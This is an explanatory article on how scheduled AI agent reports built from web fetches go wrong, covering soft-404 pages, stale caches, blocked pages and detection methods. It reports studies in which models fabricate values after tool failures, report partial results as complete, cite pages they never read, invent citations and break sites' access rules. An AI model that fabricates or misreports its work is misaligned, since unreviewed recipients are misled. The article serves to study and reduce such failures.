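# Scheduled AI reports built from web data and emailed without human review: how errors arise, spread and are caught

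## How a scheduled AI report is made and sent

A scheduled AI report is a document that an AI agent compiles and delivers at fixed times. An agent is a language model, a program trained to produce text, that can use tools to download web pages, run calculations, read files and send messages. The user writes the instruction once, in ordinary language, and picks a time. The software then repeats the work until someone stops it. People use these reports to follow prices, competitors or news, and to summarize their own email. When the agent also sends the report, the recipient may be the first person to read it.

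A *scheduled AI workflow* is a stored instruction that an agent carries out repeatedly, at set times, without a new request from the user. For example, a team that buys raw materials might have an agent collect ten prices at 7 a.m. every weekday, two from each of five websites. The agent compares them with the previous weekday's prices, writes a summary and emails it to the team. Nobody reads the email before it goes out. Each execution of the workflow is a *run*, so this team's workflow has five runs a week, or about 260 a year.

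### From the trigger to the inbox

A run begins with a trigger, which for the purchasing team is a scheduled time. The trigger sends the agent the stored instruction and the current date. The agent also needs yesterday's ten figures for comparison, which come either from the product's memory of earlier runs or from a file or old report that the agent opens. If that record is wrong or incomplete, the comparison will be too.

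Next the agent downloads the pages. A *fetch* is one attempt by a program to download a web page, so five websites require at least five fetches, and more if the agent retries failed ones. A fetch that reaches the web server returns a status code (200 for success, 404 for a page that does not exist, 503 for a server that is temporarily unavailable) and, usually, some content. The code describes only the delivery of the page, so a page returned with a 200 may still not contain the price.

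During extraction, the agent picks two numbers out of a page full of menus, advertisements and tables and passes them on, ideally with a unit, a date and a source. A figure's *provenance* is the record of which page, version and date it came from. Statistical offices that collect prices from the web treat provenance as part of the data. In its *Practical guidelines on web scraping for the HICP* (2020), a manual for the national offices that compile the EU's harmonised index of consumer prices, Eurostat assumes that every price comes with the date and time of collection, the name of the website, a product identifier and a description. Eurostat also warns that an office often cannot collect the data again if something went wrong. The page may show a different price the next day.

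The next step calculates how much each price has changed. If a price was 405.00 yesterday and is 412.50 today, the result is a rise of 7.50, or 1.9 percent. But if the page lists the price both with and without tax, and the agent has picked up the taxed price of 495.00, the same correct arithmetic gives a rise of 22 percent. The writing step then turns the numbers into sentences, and the summary opens with a sharp increase in one material. Finally, the finished text goes to a mail service, which checks the addresses but not the prices.

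No step in this chain has to reread the page. If a single model handles extraction, calculation and writing in one session, it may still have the page's text available as it writes, but it doesn't have to check that text again unless its instructions say so. A workflow can include a *checkpoint*, where it stops until a person or a program approves the result. Some products put one before outgoing mail unless the user has waived it. The purchasing team's workflow has no checkpoints.

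### Scripts and agents

Automatic collection of web data is much older than language models. An ordinary scheduled script follows fixed rules: it requests a set address, finds the element with a certain label in the page's code, and stores the number inside it. These rules break easily because they depend on the page's layout. As *Co-Scraper* (2026) notes, a site can invalidate them by inserting an element or renaming a class attribute, one of the labels that web designers use for styling. The script then can't find the price and often stops with an error, which alerts someone to the problem.

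Language-model agents cope better with such changes. *Beyond BeautifulSoup* (2026), a comparison of scraping tools on 35 websites, contrasts the fixed selectors of traditional scripts with agents that adapt to less predictable pages. If a supplier renames "Price" to "Today's rate", an agent will probably still find the number. Microsoft makes a similar case in its documentation for an agent that monitors cloud systems. A cron job, which is a script run on a schedule, returns whatever the script prints, while Microsoft's agent compares the figures with a baseline and writes a summary with recommended next steps.

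The same flexibility can let errors into the report. A script that finds no number has none to pass on, but a language model can write a fluent paragraph from an error page, half a table or last week's prices. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured how often something like this happens. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model since surpassed by newer ones, questions it could answer only by calling a tool, and made every tool return unusable data. They counted the answers that asserted an unsupported value or gave a false reason for declining. There were none in 172 trials when the tool's response carried an error status. The rate was 45 percent when the status read "ok" and a redaction mark replaced the value, and 3.5 percent when the response broke off before the value.

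The tools in that experiment represented fictional company systems, and the model had instructions to base its answer on whatever value they returned, so 45 percent is not an estimate of the error rate of a price report. I think the pattern still applies, because a web fetch also returns a status and some content, and the two can disagree.

Scripts can also fail silently. *Automatic Wrapper Adaptation by Tree Edit Distance Matching* (2011) describes scripts that keep running after a minor page change but extract incorrect data, which it considers usually even worse than a breakdown. *Applying RAP for price statistics*, guidance from ESCAP, the United Nations commission for Asia and the Pacific, describes how data can be incomplete even when the script works correctly. If a retailer stops listing some products, the script's logs show no error, but the data cover less than the statistics office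 expects.

Lerman, Minton and Knoblock (2011), in *Wrapper Maintenance*, followed 27 scripts on 23 websites from May 1999 to March 2000. They also tested a program that compared each new batch of extracted data with the last correct one. They checked 438 comparisons by hand and found 37 in which the site's layout, the data format or the script itself had changed. The program caught 35 of these, a *recall* (the share of bad items that a check flags) of 95 percent. It also flagged 13 of the 401 good batches, a *false-alarm rate* (the share of good items that a check flags by mistake) of 3 percent. More than a quarter of its alarms were false, including one about stock quotes. The program had learned its patterns from a day when most prices fell, and the new batch came from a day when most rose.

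### What scheduling products offer

Setting up the purchasing team's report no longer takes programming. OpenAI added scheduled tasks to ChatGPT in January 2025. Paying subscribers could have it act at set times and notify them by email or phone, for instance with an overview of the day's financial news at market close (Dyos, 2025, *You can now schedule ChatGPT to perform actions in the future*). OpenAI added a page for managing the tasks in June 2026 (Engadget, 2026, *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*) and made scheduled tasks available to free users in August (OpenAI, 2026, *ChatGPT release notes*).

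*Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the product, gives the current rules. Eligible paid plans allow hourly runs and exact delivery times. Free users get at most one run a day per task, in a loose window such as "morning". Users can have between 3 and 15 active tasks, depending on their plan. Some of these can be monitoring tasks, which check for changes, send a notification when something relevant happens and can use information from previous runs. This helps a team compare today's figures with yesterday's, but a wrong figure from one run can become the baseline for the next.

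Users can share a task by link. The link holds a snapshot of the title, instructions, schedule and time zone, and a recipient who accepts it gets a separate copy in their own account. If the creator later corrects the instructions, the link keeps the old version until the creator copies the link again, and colleagues' existing copies don't change. A wrong web address in the purchasing team's instruction could remain in three other accounts after its author had fixed it.

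A user can have a workflow they didn't write. Connecting a financial account to ChatGPT Finances, which OpenAI opened to free users in the United States on October 2, 2026, may create a task called "Weekly finances update". The help page has an entry for people who wonder why they received the update.

For tasks that users write themselves, OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* recommends running the job once in a normal chat and refining the result before adding the schedule. Its sample prompt, for daily meeting briefs, includes instructions to link to the original emails and flag missing details. The advice is sensible, but a trial run tests the instruction only against the sources as they are that day.

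Other companies sell similar products with different defaults. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* describes hourly, daily, weekly and weekday runs for paying users. Each run is a separate session, normally on remote machines, so the user's computer can be asleep. Mistral's *Schedule tasks* describes a preview version in which tasks can recur at intervals from daily to yearly, and each result appears in the sidebar with an unread dot. Emailing a result normally requires confirmation or advance authorisation.

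### Failed runs, missing runs and wrong reports

Suppose two of the five websites are down one morning, and the email lists six prices and names the two sites that did not respond. The team can see which part of the run failed, and someone can look up the four missing prices by hand or wait a day. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) makes the general point that the people or programs that receive the output can recover from a failure that is reported clearly and truthfully.

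A scheduled run may not happen at all. According to Anthropic, if a task runs on the user's own computer and the computer is asleep at the scheduled time, the app skips the run and later lists it in the task's history with the reason. A run can also stall if it needs permission and nobody is there to give it. A team that expects an email at 7 a.m. will soon notice if it doesn't arrive. But a monitoring task sends an email only when something has changed, so the lack of one could mean either that prices are steady or that the task has paused.

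Missed runs can also lead to misleading reports. When the computer wakes, Anthropic's app starts one catch-up run for the most recently missed time and discards any older ones. A task set for 9 a.m. might therefore run at 11 p.m. After a week with the laptop shut, the purchasing team would get one email in which "yesterday" meant a week ago, unless the instruction required the agent to check the dates.

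A report can also arrive on time but contain a *silent error*, which is a wrong or incomplete result delivered with no sign that anything failed. Some papers call this a "silent failure". A silent error often contains a *fabrication*, a specific value or statement asserted as fact although it is wrong or the data obtained do not support it. This includes values that were not invented. Kaynar and colleagues describe an agent that received only half the rows of a table, added them correctly, and reported the sum, 32,000 dollars, as the total for all rows. The true total was 48,750 dollars, but the answer would look like a success to whoever used it next. A silent error can also occur without fabrication, as when a summary leaves out one of ten prices with no notice of the omission.

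In that study, the researchers set up a tool fault in 2,100 runs. The four models tested, none of them among today's strongest, reached the correct result in 46 percent of runs, failed honestly in 37 percent and fabricated a result in 17 percent. Although wrong answers were less common than honest failures, they are the main concern because of the *detection delay*, the time between the start of an error and the moment a person learns of it. A reader can see an open failure in the email itself and may notice when an email doesn't arrive, but a wrong price can go undetected indefinitely. The product's own records may not help. The task list in Microsoft's documentation has the statuses On, Off, Ended and Failed, but none for a run that finished with the wrong number.

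If the purchasing team's agent picks up the taxed price on Monday and someone compares it with an invoice on Thursday afternoon, the detection delay is more than three days and four emails have gone out. Only Monday's email contains a clue, the 22 percent jump, because from Tuesday on the agent compares one taxed price with another and the daily change looks normal.

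## Pages that load without the requested content

In the purchasing team's bad week, the agent downloaded the right page but picked the wrong one of two prices. Sometimes the page has no price at all, even though the website returns a success code. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, measured how often this happens and tested ways to catch it before an agent uses the page.

### What status code 200 means

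*HTTP Semantics*, the 2022 standard for web requests and responses by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, specifies that the content sent with a 200 status code should represent whatever is at the requested address. But the server controls what is sent, so a shop's software can answer a request for a deleted product with the homepage and still attach a 200.

A soft 404 occurs when a site answers a request for a non-existent address with a success code (200) and its homepage or an error page. Google's *Farewell to soft 404s* (2008) discouraged site owners from doing this. Google now also uses the term for some pages with no main content, and its guide for site owners lists causes such as a broken database connection, an empty search result and a JavaScript file that did not load. Google leaves the soft 404s it detects out of its search results.

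An agent's download tool may have no such filter. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a tool that Claude models use to download pages, lists eight error codes for problems such as an invalid address or an unsupported file type, but none for a page that loads without its content. A 200 from Anthropic's server can also be confused with a 200 from the website. Anthropic's server returns a 200 to the developer's program even when a fetch fails, with the error inside the response, because the code describes only the program's exchange with Anthropic.

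### What arrives instead

Zhang sorted 4,560 responses with status 200 into seven types, one for the main content of the requested page and six for everything else. A language model assigned the types in the table. The counts include 172 responses to addresses that Zhang made up.

| Type | Example | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Main content | An article, a product page or a listing | 3,575 |
| Empty application shell | A product grid with only the word "Loading" | 354 |
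| Error or substitute page | The homepage in place of a missing page | 341 |
| Bot challenge | A captcha | 159 |
| Block page | A notice that the site does not serve the visitor's location | 83 |
| Parked domain | A hosting company's placeholder | 27 |
| Consent wall | A privacy notice in front of an article | 21 |

The most common of the six is the empty application shell. Many sites first send a frame with a menu, a footer and some empty boxes. A script then runs in the visitor's browser, requests the prices and fills the boxes. A plain download program doesn't run scripts, so it gets only the frame.

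Commercial agents have this problem too. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, placed codes on test pages and asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to report them. All three reported the codes in a page's ordinary text, but none reported a code that only a script would display. They also missed codes that were readable in the page's source but inside a script block, probably because the fetch tools remove such blocks before the model gets the page. Anthropic's documentation confirms that its tool does not support pages built by JavaScript.

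An error or substitute page is either a "not found" message or a different page from the one requested. A parked domain is a web address with no real site behind it. A supplier's address can become one if the supplier goes out of business and someone else buys the name. A consent wall blocks the article until the visitor accepts or rejects cookies.

A site's defenses may return a block page, which denies access, or a bot challenge, which requires the visitor to pass a test such as a puzzle or a script that inspects the browser. A refusal with code 403 gives the agent an error to report, but software that checks only the status can't tell a refusal with code 200 from any other page. Some challenges can also be identified by their headers, the lines of technical information sent with a page. According to Cloudflare's *Detect a Challenge Page response*, every Challenge Page from that company,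 which protects a large share of websites, has a header named "cf-mitigated" with the value "challenge". A fetch tool could check for this header without reading the text, but the model can't check for it if the tool passes on only the text. The results that Anthropic documents contain the address, the content and the retrieval time.

### Partial content and old copies

A downloaded page can contain its main text and still lack the requested content. To measure such losses, Zhang downloaded each page twice, once with a plain program and once with a browser that ran the scripts, and calculated what shares of the browser version's sentences and numerical facts also appeared in the plain version. The average of the two shares is called *retention*. If the browser version has 40 sentences and 10 numerical facts, and the plain version has 36 of those sentences and 5 of those facts, the shares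 are 0.9 and 0.5, so retention is 0.7.

Zhang counted a page as unusable if its retention was below 0.5. Among 3,307 pages where both downloads returned content, the median retention was 0.985, and only 2.3 percent scored below 0.5. But 17.3 percent lost more than a tenth of their sentences and numbers.

For a price report, the cut-off is lenient. The page in the example above passes as usable with half its numbers missing, and a page that lacks nothing except the one price the team needs would score close to 1. The rate of unusable pages therefore leaves out some pages that would be useless to the purchasing team. (A tool can also lose content by cutting off the end of a long page.)

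The content can also be complete but old. Chen and colleagues found that the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep copies of pages and reuse them, even for different customers. Every 45 minutes for about three days, the researchers asked for the current values of public counters that only go up, such as the number of blocks in the Ethereum blockchain. They could then measure the delay by dating each answer from its number. OpenAI's answers were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Google's were almost always current.

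At 7 a.m., an eleven-hour-old copy of a supplier's page would not include prices posted at midnight, so the purchasing team's report would show the old price and no change. Anthropic's tool gives the retrieval time with each page, so an agent could check the page's age. Chen and colleagues found no retrieval time in the results from OpenAI or xAI. They tested these services through the developer interfaces, and a company's scheduled product may fetch pages differently.

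A link in the report doesn't prove that the agent read the page. When Chen and colleagues asked xAI's service about news sites and other busy homepages, it cited the page in nearly every answer, including the 46 percent in which it reported that it could not read the page.

### How often a 200 is useless

Earlier measurements of blocking had mostly counted explicit refusals. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular sites with four browser setups and counted the HTTP status codes 403, 429 and 503 as blocks. They counted any code from 200 to 299 as a success, whatever the page contained.

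Zhang examined what those apparent successes contained. The study covered 10,307 web addresses from October 19 to 21, 2026. Real pages made up 7,293 of them: 2,498 from 1,507 websites of varying popularity, and 4,795 that AI systems had cited as sources in an earlier dataset. The other 3,014 were made-up addresses, two for each of the 1,507 websites. The plain program made one request per address, followed any redirects and timed out after 20 seconds. The browser-based one loaded the page in Chromium, waited for the scripts to finish and saved the visible text. It skipped one of the two made-up addresses at each site, the one used only for comparison.

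The plain program received a 200 for 60.2 percent of the real pages. By the automatic labels, 20.9 percent of those responses were unusable, including the ones with low retention. The unusable share was 26.3 percent for the 10,000 most popular sites and 23.2 percent for the cited sources, but only 9.8 percent for pages that sites recommend to language models in a file called llms.txt. Zhang drew that last group from links already known to work, which gave it an advantage.

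These figures depend on AI labels. One language model labeled every response, and an assistant based on another model, Claude, reviewed 300 of them without seeing the first label. The 300 came from a test set, about a fifth of the data, that Zhang had set aside for evaluating detectors. The first model had labeled as unusable 25.5 percent of the pages with status 200 in this set. The review lowered the estimate to 20.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 13.3 to 27.7). If the first model overcounted to the same degree everywhere, the rate for all pages would be about 16 percent instead of 20.9, though Zhang does not make this adjustment.

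In a small human check, Zhang labeled 60 of the reviewed pages by hand and agreed with Claude on 47 of the 57 that could be decided. Zhang and the AI reviewer then discussed the ten disagreements, and Claude's label stood in all of them. In six cases, Zhang had judged the browser version or the live site instead of the plain download. That explanation is plausible, but the initial agreement on 47 of 57 pages is the only independent comparison between human and machine.

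The made-up addresses, each formed by adding a random 16-character string to a site's address, gave a clearer result because a page that doesn't exist can't have the right content. Of the sites that responded, 13.1 percent returned status code 200, which signals success. The labeling model classed 28 of these 172 pages as real content. If the purchasing team's stored instruction contains a mistyped web address, or a supplier renames a page, the agent may receive an unrelated list of products.

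All of Zhang's requests came from one network location, and other locations or browsers would meet different defenses. Gundelach and colleagues saw open blocks on 15.2 percent of sites when Chromium ran without a visible window, but on about 7 percent with the same browser in a normal window or with Firefox. Blocking also varied by hosting company, with at least one of the four setups blocked on 37 percent of the sites hosted by Cloudflare and 5 percent of those hosted by Google. In Zhang's data, four document and publishing sites accounted for 67 percent of the block pages and challenges among the cited sources, so a team that relies on one of those four will meet them much more often than the average suggests.

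The 20 percent is also a rate across pages, not the chance that a given page fails on a given day. Zhang visited each page during a single three-day period, so the result could mean that one page in five never works or that every page fails one day in five. For a team with five sources, the first case would mean one dead source on average, which a careful trial run should reveal. In the second case, if failures were independent, at least one source would fail on 67 percent of days (1 − 0.8⁵), and a successful trial run would prove little. The real pattern is probably a mix, since a shell tends to appear every day while a bot challenge may appear only on some days.

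### Catching bad pages with simple rules

Zhang's best simple detector needs no language model. It flags a page if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The page has fewer than 930 characters of visible text. Shells, challenges and block pages are usually short.
- The page resembles the site's response to a made-up address. The detector splits both texts into three-word sequences and divides the number they share by the number that occur in either. A result of 0.3 or more raises the flag. This works only on sites that answer made-up addresses with a 200.
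- The request was for a page deeper in the site, but the server redirected it to the homepage.

Zhang chose these thresholds on one set of websites and tested them on another. On the reviewed sample, the detector had a recall of 0.86 and a false-alarm rate of 0.056. However, 31 of the 99 unusable responses came from made-up addresses, which the second rule catches almost by design, and recall on real pages alone was 0.79.

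If 20 of 100 real pages that arrive with status 200 are unusable, the detector flags about 16 of them and passes the other 4. It also mistakenly flags 4 or 5 of the 80 good pages. So it raises about 20 flags, most of them correct, and about 5 percent of the pages it passes are still bad. Without the detector, the agent would accept all 20 bad pages.

Most of the success came from the length rule. Used alone, with its own threshold, it caught 81 percent of the unusable real pages, with a false-alarm rate of 7 percent. The comparison with a made-up address, used alone, caught only 7 percent of them.

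The combined detector missed 14 of the 99 unusable responses. Nine of the 14 were shells with enough menu, marketing or licence text to pass the length rule, including product grids that were still loading and sports pages without scores. Price reports are at risk because a shop's page may have hundreds of words even when the price is missing.

### Why a language model missed so many

Zhang tested whether a language model could tell if a page contained the requested content. He or she gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, the requested and final addresses, the status code, the title and the first 3,000 characters of text, and had it choose one of the seven types. The model found only 57 percent of the unusable responses, or 50 percent on real pages, with about the same false-alarm rate as the simple rules.

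Qwen3-32B caught 92 percent of the challenges but only 33 percent of the shells, which made up 48 of the 99 unusable responses and about three-quarters of those it missed. A challenge contains words that identify it, such as a request to prove that the visitor is human. A shell contains the shop's real name, product categories and delivery terms, so a reader needs to know what the full page contains to see that something is missing. The model that produced Zhang's automatic labels had an excerpt from the browser version for comparison, but Qwen3-32B did not.

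A stronger model might do better, and in at least one informal test a model did recognize a shell. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, a tester's notes, describes a programming tutorial that loaded with only its title, a preview notice and a placeholder for a menu. Claude correctly reported that the code examples were missing because the page needed JavaScript. But the test was about what the tool had fetched, and a gap is easier to notice there than in a run that has to produce ten prices.

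A text classifier that Zhang trained on labeled pages reached a recall of 0.91, but it also flagged 13 percent of the good pages, and 27 percent of the good pages among cited sources. When Zhang adjusted both detectors to a false-alarm rate of 5 percent on the reviewed sample, the simple rules did better, with a recall of 0.84 against the classifier's 0.69.

### Opening flagged pages in a browser

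A flag is useful only if the agent can act on it. The obvious remedy is to open the page in a real browser, which runs the scripts that load the missing content. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a first fetch tool that made plain requests and failed on documentation sites built with JavaScript. The developers replaced it with one that opens every page in a browser.

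Zhang compared five policies on 920 test pages that had returned a 200 status, using the automatic labels. The table shows three. The other two flagged pages with trained detectors instead of the simple rules. They accepted slightly fewer bad downloads (6.4 and 6.2 percent) and took slightly longer.

| Policy | Pages with usable content | Bad plain downloads accepted | Average time per page |
|---|---|---|---|
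| Never open a browser | 74.3% | 25.7% | 2.5 seconds |
| Open every page in a browser | 80.3% | 0% | 20.6 seconds |
| Open only pages flagged by the simple rules | 81.4% | 7.8% | 5.8 seconds |

Opening only the flagged pages in the browser, about a fifth of the total, gave slightly more usable content than opening all of them. This is possible because the browser sometimes does worse than the plain program, either failing to load a page or being blocked when the plain program was not. The zero in the second row means only that the agent never relied on a bad plain download. Almost 20 percent of the pages had no usable content in the browser either, and an agent could accept one of those as real.

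The time saved matters to a company that downloads thousands of pages, but the purchasing team could open its five in a browser in less than two minutes. For a report that small, it would make sense to fetch each page both ways and compare the results, as Zhang did to find the partial content. Even if the results matched, the page could still be incomplete. Zhang checked 47 pages in an ordinary desktop browser and found that the automated browser had missed main content on three.

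### How bad pages look like changes in the world

Zhang also showed what happens when a later calculation assumes that every page returned with HTTP status 200 contains the requested content. The sources came from ExpertQA, a dataset in which experts had judged whether sources cited by AI systems supported the systems' claims. Each claim came with the passage that served as evidence in 2023. Zhang downloaded the pages again and had a language model judge whether the old passage and the current page each supported the claim. If only the old passage did, the source had apparently changed.

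When Zhang counted every HTTP 200 response as content, 274 of 1,254 sources (21.9 percent) appeared to have changed. After Zhang excluded the pages labeled unusable, the count fell to 57 of 981 (5.8 percent). The other 217 apparent changes came from pages that the program had not properly obtained: 96 were error pages, substitutes or parked domains, 73 were blocks or challenges, and 48 were shells or partial pages. The simple detector removed much but not all of the distortion, lowering the figure to 10.2 percent. The language model that judged support may have made mistakes, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

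The purchasing team's agent also compares today's page with yesterday's figures every morning. If a supplier's website starts sending a bot challenge overnight, the agent may report that the supplier has withdrawn a product that is still on sale at the same price.

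## Blocked pages and unreliable sources

When an agent recognizes that it can't get a page, it can leave a gap in the report or look for the missing figure elsewhere. Looking elsewhere is often sensible, but the search may lead to a page that only resembles the right one. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents tell such pages from the right ones.

### Copies, other versions and look-alikes

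Liu and colleagues divide replacements for a blocked page into three kinds. A *copy* has the same content in the same version, such as a web archive snapshot. *Another version* is the same work at a different stage, such as an earlier release of a dataset, and its numbers may differ. A *look-alike* resembles the original in title, author or topic but is a different work or has no verifiable link to the original. Unofficial mirrors count as look-alikes, even if their numbers are right.

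When a page is blocked, the agent should take the figure from a copy if it can reach one, even when other pages rank higher in the search results. If it can reach only another version, it may use that but must say that it isn't the version requested. If it can reach neither, it should give no figure and explain what blocked the page. If only the user can remove the barrier, for instance by logging in, the agent should ask them to. Breaking a site's access rules, for example by solving a captcha meant for a human, also counts as a failure.

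Suppose one of the purchasing team's five websites belongs to a national statistics office, which publishes the average import price of a metal every month. This morning's release gives 2,480 dollars a tonne, up from 2,310 last month. The agent runs into a bot challenge, searches for the page's title and finds an unofficial mirror that still shows last month's release. It takes the 2,310, compares it with the 2,310 in its records, and writes that the price has not changed. The price has risen by 7.4 percent, but nothing in the email looks odd.

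An archived snapshot of this morning's release would have been a copy. Last month's release on the office's own site would have been another version, which the agent could have used if it had named the month and said that the new release was unavailable. With neither available, the agent should leave the price blank in the email and mention the bot challenge. Asking for help is harder in a scheduled run than in Liu and colleagues' test, where the agent had a tool for asking the user questions. Nobody is there to answer at 7 a.m., so the agent has to put its request in the email.

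### Thirteen models and nine kinds of barrier

The test has 855 tasks. In each one, the user gives the agent a link and asks for something on that page. The barriers are of nine kinds:

- deleted or moved pages
- retired versions of a page or data service
- pages whose data are obsolete or no longer there
- tests that require a human
- logins
- paywalls
- rules against bots
- legal restrictions
- overloaded or broken servers

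A barrier stays in place for the whole task, so trying again never helps.

Of the 855 tasks, 675 take place in a sandbox, a simulated web of 161 sites with its own search engine, web archive and shops. Liu and colleagues wrote 225 requests and ran each with the same wording in three settings: with the page available, with the page blocked but a copy or another version within reach, and with the page blocked and nothing valid to replace it. An agent that always answered, or always declined, would therefore fail in one of the blocked settings. Copies carried the original's value, while every other version and look-alike had a different invented value, so the researchers could tell from the number which page an agent had used.

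The other 180 tasks replay recorded responses from real barriers on 121 sites, 20 for each kind.

The thirteen models ranged from old ones such as GPT-4o mini to GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Most were small or cheap, and they did not include the strongest models of late 2026. On average, they succeeded in 89.4 percent of the sandbox tasks when the page was available and 43.7 percent when it was blocked. Their average success rate on the replayed pages was 63.4 percent. When the sandbox had no valid source, the models correctly reported this 58.0 percent of the time on average, ranging from 19.1 percent (MiniMax 3.1 Flash) to 88.0 percent (Claude Haiku 5.5).

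The sandbox was designed to be hard. Its search engine ranked look-alikes near the top, and the valid replacements were in places like archives and scholarly indexes, an average of 4.2 steps away. On the replayed pages, an ordinary search for the title was sometimes enough, and the models found a valid replacement in 70.1 percent of the tasks that had one, compared with 35.2 percent in the sandbox. The 43.7 percent therefore reflects unfavorable conditions, and a price report that meets a blocked page on the open web would probably do better. But the replayed tasks don't represent everyday browsing either, because they include as many tasks for rare barriers as for common ones. The models also broke access rules more often on the replayed pages, in 17.7 percent of tasks compared with 11.0 percent in the sandbox.

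### Why finding more replacements was not enough

The table gives sandbox results for four of the models. The second column covers tasks with a valid replacement, and the third covers tasks in which other versions or look-alikes competed with the best source.

| Model | Found a valid replacement | Handled competing pages correctly | Reported honestly that none existed | Success on all blocked tasks |
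|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 50.6% | 68.4% | 57.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27.6% | 49.0% | 88.0% | 56.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.7% | 46.0% | 78.2% | 55.8% |
| MiniMax 3.1 Flash | 42.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% | 27.1% |

MiniMax found valid replacements much more often than Claude Haiku, but its overall success rate was less than half of Claude Haiku's. A model that keeps searching until it has a number will find more of the copies that exist, but when there are none, it will end up accepting a page that only looks like a copy. Claude Haiku missed many copies but rarely accepted a bad page. When nobody reads a report before it goes out, a missed copy leaves a gap that recipients can see, while a number from a bad page is an error with no visible sign.

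An agent can also find a valid page but mislead the reader by not saying which version it used. The second column does not account for this. GPT-6.1 Sol found a valid replacement in 48.7 percent of the blocked sandbox tasks that had one, but fully succeeded on only about 33 percent of them. The 33 percent figure follows from its overall rate of 55.8 percent and its honest-reporting rate of 78.2 percent on tasks without a replacement, since each kind made up half of the blocked tasks.

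A model can be both persistent and careful, though. On the replayed pages, GPT-6.1 Sol found 95.5 percent of the available replacements and reported honestly in 82.6 percent of the tasks that had no replacement.

Liu and colleagues tested explicit instructions on one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They gave it a list of access rules and a checklist for its final answer. The checklist required the model to name every page it used, state how each substitute related to the requested page, and say what had blocked the original. Success on blocked tasks rose from 57.8 to 70.7 percent, and honest reporting from 68.4 to 82.7 percent. Some of the gain may be specific to this test, because the instructions spelled out the scoring rules. Even with the instructions, the model succeeded far less often on blocked pages than on available ones (96.9 percent). Running the same model without the checklist in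 Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, raised success only to 59.8 percent. The purchasing team could add such a checklist to its stored instruction in a few minutes.

### Old information from genuine pages

An agent can also reach a good page and use it badly. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers from late May and early June 2025.

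Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy problems at 20 percent. Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing total, with sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with about 18 percent for the other three assistants combined. Accuracy hardly differed between the assistants.

These rates describe products from mid-2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen to 37 percent, from 51 percent in a December 2024 round. The method also had weaknesses, because the journalists were judging how assistants treated their own employers' work, and each question included an instruction to use that broadcaster's material where possible. The EBU suspects that this wording led Gemini to credit broadcasters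 whose pages it had not cited. No later round seems to have replaced the study. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a news report from July, still quotes the 2025 rates.

Outdated information was one of the most common faults. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer even included the date of his death. Another Copilot answer cited a 2006 BBC article as evidence that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. The article was genuine, and the claim had presumably been true when the BBC published it. In 2008, an old article about United Airlines was mistaken for news because it had no date, and it did real damage.

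Mixing pages from different dates causes a related error. Of the assistants' answers about the death toll of the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, 47 percent had significant problems other than sourcing. A death toll rises for days, so two articles can give different numbers and both be right for their dates. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combined articles from different times into one misleading account. The purchasing team's agent would make the same error if it compared one supplier's price from today with another's from last week.

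More recent tests have also found outdated answers. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a study in which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots voters' questions before the US midterm elections. In October 2026, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent had errors that could mislead a voter, for instance by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. When asked about voting in a Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

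Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had run part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared this interface with the website and got similar results. A company that builds its own scheduled workflow would normally use the developer interface too, so it might also be running without those safeguards. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections.

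The 13.9 percent combines old information with information that was never right. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), another test of election answers, counted them separately and found that 6 percent of answers were outdated, 6 percent inaccurate and a further 16 percent incomplete or unclear. Results depend heavily on the questions. CyberScoop reported on a study that retested two models on voting questions in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026 and found no errors, though the answers linked to a state election website less than 40 percent of the time.

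### What a citation does and does not show

A link to the official site lets the reader check the answer there, but a citation alone shows only where a figure is said to come from. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and Huber, 2026) divides checking a citation into three questions: whether the link works, whether the page is about the right subject, and whether it supports the specific claim. The mirror in the purchasing team's example passes the first two. It would also pass the third if the checker looked only for the number 2,310 and ignored the month.

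A program can check whether a cited page exists by requesting its address, although some pages that fail still return a 200 status code. Checking whether the page supports the text requires reading it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) also distinguishes sources that don't exist from sources that exist but don't support the text. The EBU study found both. Several assistants invented plausible links, some of them to the broadcasters' own sites. ChatGPT gave a detailed answer about China's exports, but a Swiss journalist found that many of its numbers were in neither of the two sources it cited. Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

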